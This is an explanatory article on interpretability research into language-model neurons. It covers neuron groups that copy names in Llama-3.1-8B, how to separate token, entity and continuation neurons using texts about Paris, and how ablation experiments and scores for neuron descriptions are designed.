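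For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five most important neurons in every layer except the last two, where importance was spread over too many neurons. They linked two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than expected by chance. They then used a standard network-clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that were "always on", meaning important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

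A neuron can be in such a group without doing anything important, so the next step was to remove neurons on ten million new prompts. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ its probability after the change. A value of 0 means nothing changed. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token keeps a probability of 82%, and 0.7 means that it keeps 50%.

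A group had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Those layers could be all or some of the layers the group spans.

| Test | Neurons removed in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | the group | at least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | all except the "always on" neurons | at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | all except the group and the "always on" neurons | at most 0.2 |

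For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. The groups only partly explain these prompts, because the tests leave attention and all the other feed-forward layers untouched. In a smaller comparison, groups with shuffled members covered about 3% of prompts, while the real groups covered about 10%. So the grouping adds something, but not all of the 10.3% should count as evidence of meaningful groups.

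Shilov and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 of the groups by what they do. They warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of the prompts these groups explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

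Copying from the context shares the last row with arithmetic and the recall of facts, so it accounts for at most 3.7% of the groups. Sub-word completion includes finishing a name that the tokenizer has split. The labelling model's instructions define this as completing a name from its spelling, and give as examples groups for names that begin with "St" or "Kn" and groups for the endings of Korean or Scandinavian surnames. These would be groups for spelling patterns, not particular people. A group that completes "Barack" with "Obama" might have been counted under common phrases. There is no separate figure for names.

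### Seven neurons that help copy a name

One of the neuron groups copies an entity from earlier in the prompt. In the published example, the prompt warns of malware disguised as a program called Delta.exe and ends with "should check the". Llama-3.1-8B predicts "Delta" with a probability that rounds to 1.00. When the researchers remove seven neurons in four of the layers from 23 to 27, the model's top prediction becomes "location", with a probability of 0.85.

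The change is large for seven of the 57,344 neurons in these four layers. But nothing suggests that any of the seven responds to Delta in particular. Shilov and colleagues describe the group's function as copying an entity, and they found it because the neurons were important together on many prompts. Unlike the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, the group doesn't seem to be tied to one person, place or thing.

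It is unclear how general the group is. The example reads like a stock warning that a website might repeat for thousands of programs, changing only the file name. The group might therefore work mainly in sentences like this, where the program's name is almost certain to come next. The researchers point out that telling a broad behaviour from a narrow template requires varied prompts. They tested another group this way, as described below, but not this one.

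If the seven neurons help copy many different names, their fixed write vectors can't supply the names, so attention presumably does. A generic word replaced "Delta", which also fits the idea that the neurons affect whether the model copies at all. Eight more layers of attention follow layer 23, so neurons in that layer could influence heads that fetch the name. Feucht and colleagues found that heads that copy single tokens are more likely to be in late layers, though in a different Llama model. Alternatively, earlier heads could fetch the name and the neurons could respond to that. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the group may work alongside induction heads, but they didn't test this.

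The study also couldn't have found neurons that help by being active on a name's earlier mention, such as the first "Delta" in the example. It measured and removed neurons only at the last token of each prompt, which there is "the".

### When one neuron is enough, and when it isn't

The researchers also tested how much each member of a group matters. They took 100 prompts on which the copying group had passed the three tests, and removed all the other neurons in its four layers except those that are always on. With all seven members in place, the average divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.05. When they also removed neuron 6134 in layer 23, the divergence rose to 7.37. If the model had originally been certain of a token, a divergence that large would mean the token's probability had fallen to less than 0.1%.

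So one neuron can be critical to copying, at least under these conditions. Over 57,000 other neurons in these layers were already off, and some of them might normally make up for its loss. The published figures don't show what happens when only neuron 6134 is off. The result is an average over 100 prompts, so the neuron is unlikely to be specific to a single name, unless most of those prompts involve the same one.

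Results are very different for a group of six neurons that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". The group has one neuron in each of six layers from 2 to 14. (The GPT-2 " an" neuron is different because it predicts "an" itself.) On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four "always on" neurons, and removing the other neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053.

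The group as a whole matters a great deal, but removing any one neuron from it has almost no effect. These figures come from the same kind of test as the one for neuron 6134, with nearly all the other neurons in the group's layers removed.

| Members of the "an" group removed | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the strongest (layer 14, 11888) and one other (layer 5, 3846) | 0.65 |
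| those two and a third (layer 12, 14182) | 2.20 |
| all except the strongest | 0.68 |
| all six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can produce most of the effect alone, but two of the others can largely replace it, with a divergence of about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting* because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

Neurons that respond to a name might follow either pattern. If they behave like the "an" group, removing them one at a time would not show what they do, as in the invented example with three neurons for Michael Jordan. If one of them is as critical as neuron 6134, removing it could stop the model from copying the name at all, but the model might then fail to copy other names as well.

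## Which experiments separate a token detector, an entity detector and a continuation neuron?

To tell the three kinds of neuron apart, researchers need to find texts on which they behave differently, then change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the next-token prediction. "Paris" is a good name to test because it refers to a city and to several people. Neuron 231 in layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B, which Yona and colleagues found under several spellings of the city's name, is already a candidate for the city.

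### Five texts about Paris

The table shows the predicted activations of idealised neurons at the word in bold. "Active" means far from the neuron's usual value in either direction, because a gated neuron can respond with a negative activation.

| Text | Token detector for " Paris" | Entity detector for the city | Continuation neuron for " Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We flew to the French capital, **Paris**" | active | active | silent |
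| "We met the hotel heiress **Paris**" | active | silent | silent |
| "We love the city where the Eiffel Tower **stands**" | silent | active | silent |
| "The capital of France **is**" | silent | perhaps active | active |
| "The capital of France is home **to**" | silent | perhaps active | silent |

The texts about the heiress and the Eiffel Tower separate a token detector from an entity detector. The last two texts separate an entity detector from a continuation neuron, because the city is relevant in both but its name comes next only after "is". The entity detector is marked "perhaps" there because the model may represent the city at another position, such as " France".

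A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the clue to who or what a name refers to must come before the name. Every neuron therefore has the same activation at " Paris" in "Paris Hilton arrived" as in "Paris in the spring". "Paris, Texas" has the same problem, but "the Texas town of Paris" doesn't. The two texts about the capital of France are also identical up to "is", so a continuation neuron for " Paris" would be active at that word in both. The longer text is useful only for measurements at "to".

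The clue might activate the neuron by itself, so each text should be paired with one that has a different name. "We met the hotel heiress Nicky", about Paris Hilton's sister, would show how much of the response comes from the words before the name. "The capital of Italy is" would identify neurons that promote capitals in general. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Arora and colleagues used to switch answers between capitals and states, could otherwise be mistaken for a continuation neuron for " Paris".

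Testing the neuron on other people and places called Paris would further narrow down what it detects. A neuron that is active for the French city and the Texas town, but not for Paris Hilton or the Trojan prince, may detect places called Paris.

Each row would need dozens of texts, and real neurons will probably fall between the columns. A neuron whose average activations for the five rows, in order, are 8, 6, 1, 0 and 0 is mainly a token detector with a slight preference for the city. One with averages of 8, 1, 5, 4 and 4 is much closer to an entity detector. Neuron 231 may be too early in the model to respond to the Eiffel Tower text, so the heiress text is a fairer test for it.

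### How often neuron descriptions failed in 2023

Even a convincing description of a neuron can fail tests like these. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL that scored at least 0.8. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fit the description.

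On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted those descriptions. Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall because they treat the description as the prediction. The terms swap if the neuron is treated as the detector, as in the earlier discussion. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures and is 1 for a perfect description, was 0.56.

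One description linked a neuron to proper names, especially those of mathematicians, scientists and artists. The neuron was active on Einstein's name but not Stephen Hawking's, and it was also active in a sentence that mentioned a software engineer but contained no name.

This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a neuron that responds strongly to one name and very weakly to many other words would do badly. OpenAI's scores did not predict which descriptions would pass (the correlation was −0.1), though all 300 descriptions had scores in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1.

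The causal test went worse. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "The capital of Canada is" while the researchers replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt that named another country. If the model relied on those neurons to identify the country, its answer should have changed to the other country's capital.

Huang and colleagues found that neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these, or about 1,300 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

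Those results are now mostly of historical interest. They concern a 2019 model and the first large set of automatic neuron descriptions, and later work has found single neurons with large effects in Llama and Qwen. However, the later experiments mostly multiplied a neuron's activation or set it to an extreme value. Few replaced the activation with its value from a text about something else, which is a harder test to pass.

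### Scoring detection and output separately

Since 2025, several groups have given neurons or features one score for what activates them and another for what they do to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose output vectors best match the direction the feature writes. If $T$ is the set of tokens that activate the feature most strongly and $L$ is the list of 20, then

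$$\text{input score} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}.$$

For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at whichever token in $L$ the model then ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$\text{output score} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

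(The full definition subtracts the same quantity without the amplification, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.)

A feature's input and output scores can differ widely. A feature in layer 8 that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 whose direction matches "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced coherent sentences about hair.

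Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both, and even those tended to promote words that go with the word they detect. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Amplifying the "primary" feature makes the model write "school", even though the feature's direction matches the output vectors for "primary". The weights alone therefore can't show whether a neuron detects a token or predicts it. If neurons behave like this feature, activating a token detector for " Paris" should make the model write " Hilton" or ", France", and activating a continuation neuron should make it write " Paris".

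In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) included 80 ordinary neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their tests. They compared the usual descriptions, based on the texts that activate a neuron most, with two kinds based on its output. For one, a language model wrote a description from the tokens that best and worst matched the neuron's write vector. For the other, the researchers amplified the neuron on 32 random prompts and based the description on the tokens whose logits changed most.

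The detection test used ten new sentences, five that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that should not. A description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. The output test used three sets of generated text. The model wrote one set with the neuron amplified and the other two with different neurons amplified. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

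Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on detection, and those based on output did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two generally worked best. But for neurons and features in feed-forward layers, even the best descriptions passed the output test only 45% to 50% of the time. So an accurate description of what a neuron detects often doesn't explain its effect on the output.

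The detection test is also too lenient for names. The description "the city of Paris" would pass the test for a neuron that responds to all cities, as long as the five neutral sentences don't mention any city.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions of what activates each feature with descriptions of what it promotes, by hand, for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the promoted concept was a more general version of what activates the feature. For the other 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active in text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated descriptions may be more common among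 features in general.

Descriptions based on output can also suggest activating texts that a search for top examples missed. For 1,850 features that had never been active in the available data, the researchers wrote prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in feed-forward layers. The same method might reveal responses in a candidate Paris neuron that nobody thought to look for.

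Even if a neuron promotes the same thing it detects, it may not represent a person or place. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins (2026)* describes a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee". Both its activity and its effect on the output centred on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". Features in other layers had the same label but behaved differently. A "Paris" label could be wrong in the same way, and testing the neuron on text about Paris Hilton would show this, just as text about coffins does for the "coffee" feature.

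A fuller scoring system, *FADE* (2025), rates a description on four measures. Applied to the description "the city of Paris", they would work like this:

- *Clarity* is high if new texts written about the city activate the neuron more than random texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if the neuron reacts strongly to existing texts about the city.
- *Purity* is high if the texts that activate the neuron are about the city and not about other things.
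- *Faithfulness* is high if amplifying the neuron makes the model write about the city.

Tests in *FADE* showed that methods relying on just one measure often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions. Its four measures would still need some adjustment for names. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which uses the same four, has a language model rate how well each text matches a description as 0, 1 or 2 and, like *FADE*, discards the texts rated 1. A text about Paris, Texas might well get a 1, although it is one of the most useful texts for deciding what the neuron detects.

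Faithfulness also doesn't require the model to write the name. Text about the Louvre and the Seine would count as a match for the city of Paris, even if amplifying the neuron made the token " Paris" less likely.

### Testing the neuron's effect on the name

A causal test should start with a text that mentions the name once and stops where the name is likely to come next, such as *The French capital, Paris, was quiet. Few tourists had come to*. A token or entity detector would be active at " Paris", and a continuation neuron would be active at the final "to".

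A continuation neuron should have a clearly positive direct effect on the logit of " Paris" at "to". A detector at the first " Paris" can affect that logit only indirectly, so researchers have to ablate the detector and see whether the logit falls.

These experiments should ablate the neuron at one position at a time. Yona and colleagues suppressed their entity cells by scaling the activation at every position in the prompt. They think the effect comes mainly from positions where the cell would normally be active, which is plausible, but in a text where the name is due twice, this method would not separate detection from continuation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, and Shilov and colleagues changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt, which would miss anything a neuron does at an earlier mention of the name.

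Estimates from gradients can't replace ablation here. The method that Arora and colleagues use to trace connections between neurons treats the attention weights as fixed. It could detect a name neuron whose output an attention head copies, but not one that helps by making the head attend to the name, whereas ablation would detect both.

The test must also distinguish between helping the model repeat a name and helping it recall facts about what the name refers to. After ablating a neuron at the first " Paris", researchers could measure the logit of " Paris" where the name should appear again, and the logit of " Seine" after *The river that runs through Paris is the*. If only the " Paris" logit falls, the neuron probably helps with copying. If only the " Seine" logit falls, the neuron helps the model recall facts about the city but not repeat its name. If both fall, the neuron may carry information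 about the city's identity that both tasks use, or the ablation may have caused general damage.

Yona and colleagues measured only recall of facts, but they usefully set the baseline of their scale with names unfamiliar to Qwen2.5-7B. The drop in recall about Obama presumably means that Qwen did little better than with an unfamiliar name. A test of repetition could use a similar baseline, the logit of " Paris" when another city replaces the first mention.

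Because models can copy tokens without recognising a name, the test should also include prompts that give the city's name in Russian and require it in English.

### Controls, and the errors they prevent

Ablating a Paris neuron could lower the logit of " Paris" just because it disturbs the model. Ablating the London and Rome neurons in the same texts would show how much disturbance alone lowers that logit. Researchers should also ablate the Paris neuron in texts about London. If it is nearly inactive there, as the Obama cell may be on " Trump", ablating it will change little, so they should instead subtract from the residual stream at " London" the same vector that ablation removes at " Paris".

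The comparison names should be about as common in the training data as the target and have the same number of tokens. A model's recall about rare names is probably easier to disrupt, and the model can fail at any token of a longer name. If " Paris" is compared with an obscure town whose name takes three tokens, any difference could come from the town's rarity or the length of its name.

The usual control is to ablate the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Yavuz describes an example from Cammarata's essay in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons left it at 0.91.

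This control is necessary, but Yavuz shows that it isn't enough. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, he chose 12 neurons by their effect and set them to zero. This shrank the gap between the logits of the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions. But because the experiment measured the logits of letters, an effect on a question about France doesn't show that these are Paris neurons.

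**Mean ablation.** Yavuz then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from other questions about capitals, and the gap hardly changed. The neurons were almost equally active on every question, typically at about 2.5 and varying by only about 0.12. The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions. The 12 neurons may have helped the model answer this type of question, but there is no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

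The arithmetic is simple. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the text and $\bar a$ its average on comparison texts. Then

$$\text{zero ablation removes } a\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{mean ablation removes } (a-\bar a)\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

If $a$ is 2.6 and $\bar a$ is 2.5, zero ablation removes 26 times as much as mean ablation. Arora and colleagues also note that setting activations to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

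What mean ablation removes also depends on which texts are used to compute the average. An average over ordinary text would leave only what the neuron adds everywhere, so ablation would also remove anything it contributes for cities in general. An average over other cities' names, at the same position, would remove only what distinguishes Paris from them. Using both would show how much of the neuron's effect is specific to Paris.

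Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity and kept the best, which gives a neuron nine chances to succeed. If a useless neuron had a 5% chance at each strength, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at least once $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%, of the time. The real chances aren't independent, so this figure is only illustrative. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing one strength using one set of names and testing it on another.

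Researchers should also ablate the candidate neuron together with the neurons most likely to replace it, because neurons can compensate for one another, like the group that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an".

Testing neurons in groups can mislead in the opposite way, by making neurons look indispensable when others could have the same effect. Yavuz also used questions such as *What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?* He took activations from a simpler question, whose answer was France, and inserted them into 12 neurons at the last token. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, such insertions made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while insertions into random neurons never did.

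He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been unsure, with an original gap under 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 where the gap was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results. An effect on " Paris" therefore means little unless we know the size of the original gap.

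Part of the effect was simply disruption, since inserting activations from an unrelated question also removed typically 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. A test on Paris should include this comparison, because a fall in the logit of " Paris" doesn't show that the inserted activations carried information about a specific alternative.

### Results that would count for and against

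In the clearest positive result, a neuron would be active at the first mention of " Paris" when the name refers to the city but not when it refers to the heiress. Setting that neuron to its average for other cities, at that position only, would lower the logit of " Paris" where the name is due again. Making the same change to the residual stream in matching texts about London would have little effect on the logit of " London". Changing London's own neuron would lower the logit of " London" but have little effect on " Paris".

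Suppose a model is asked to repeat a placeholder X. Activating the neuron at X, at a normal strength, should also make the model favour " Paris" well above " London", " France" and " Seine". If the neuron passed both tests on many new texts, with the strength chosen beforehand, that would be strong evidence that a neuron that detects a name helps the model predict the same name. If the neuron also responded to the heiress, it could still help with prediction, but as a token detector.

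Researchers could test whether a Paris neuron helps the model produce the name by removing it together with its likely replacements (joint ablation). The clearest evidence that it doesn't would be a model that lost facts about Paris but remained as likely to write " Paris", even when it couldn't copy the tokens. That would mean the neurons help the model recall facts about the city but not produce its name. If " Paris" and " London" became less likely by the same amount, the neurons would more likely be part of a general mechanism for repeating names.
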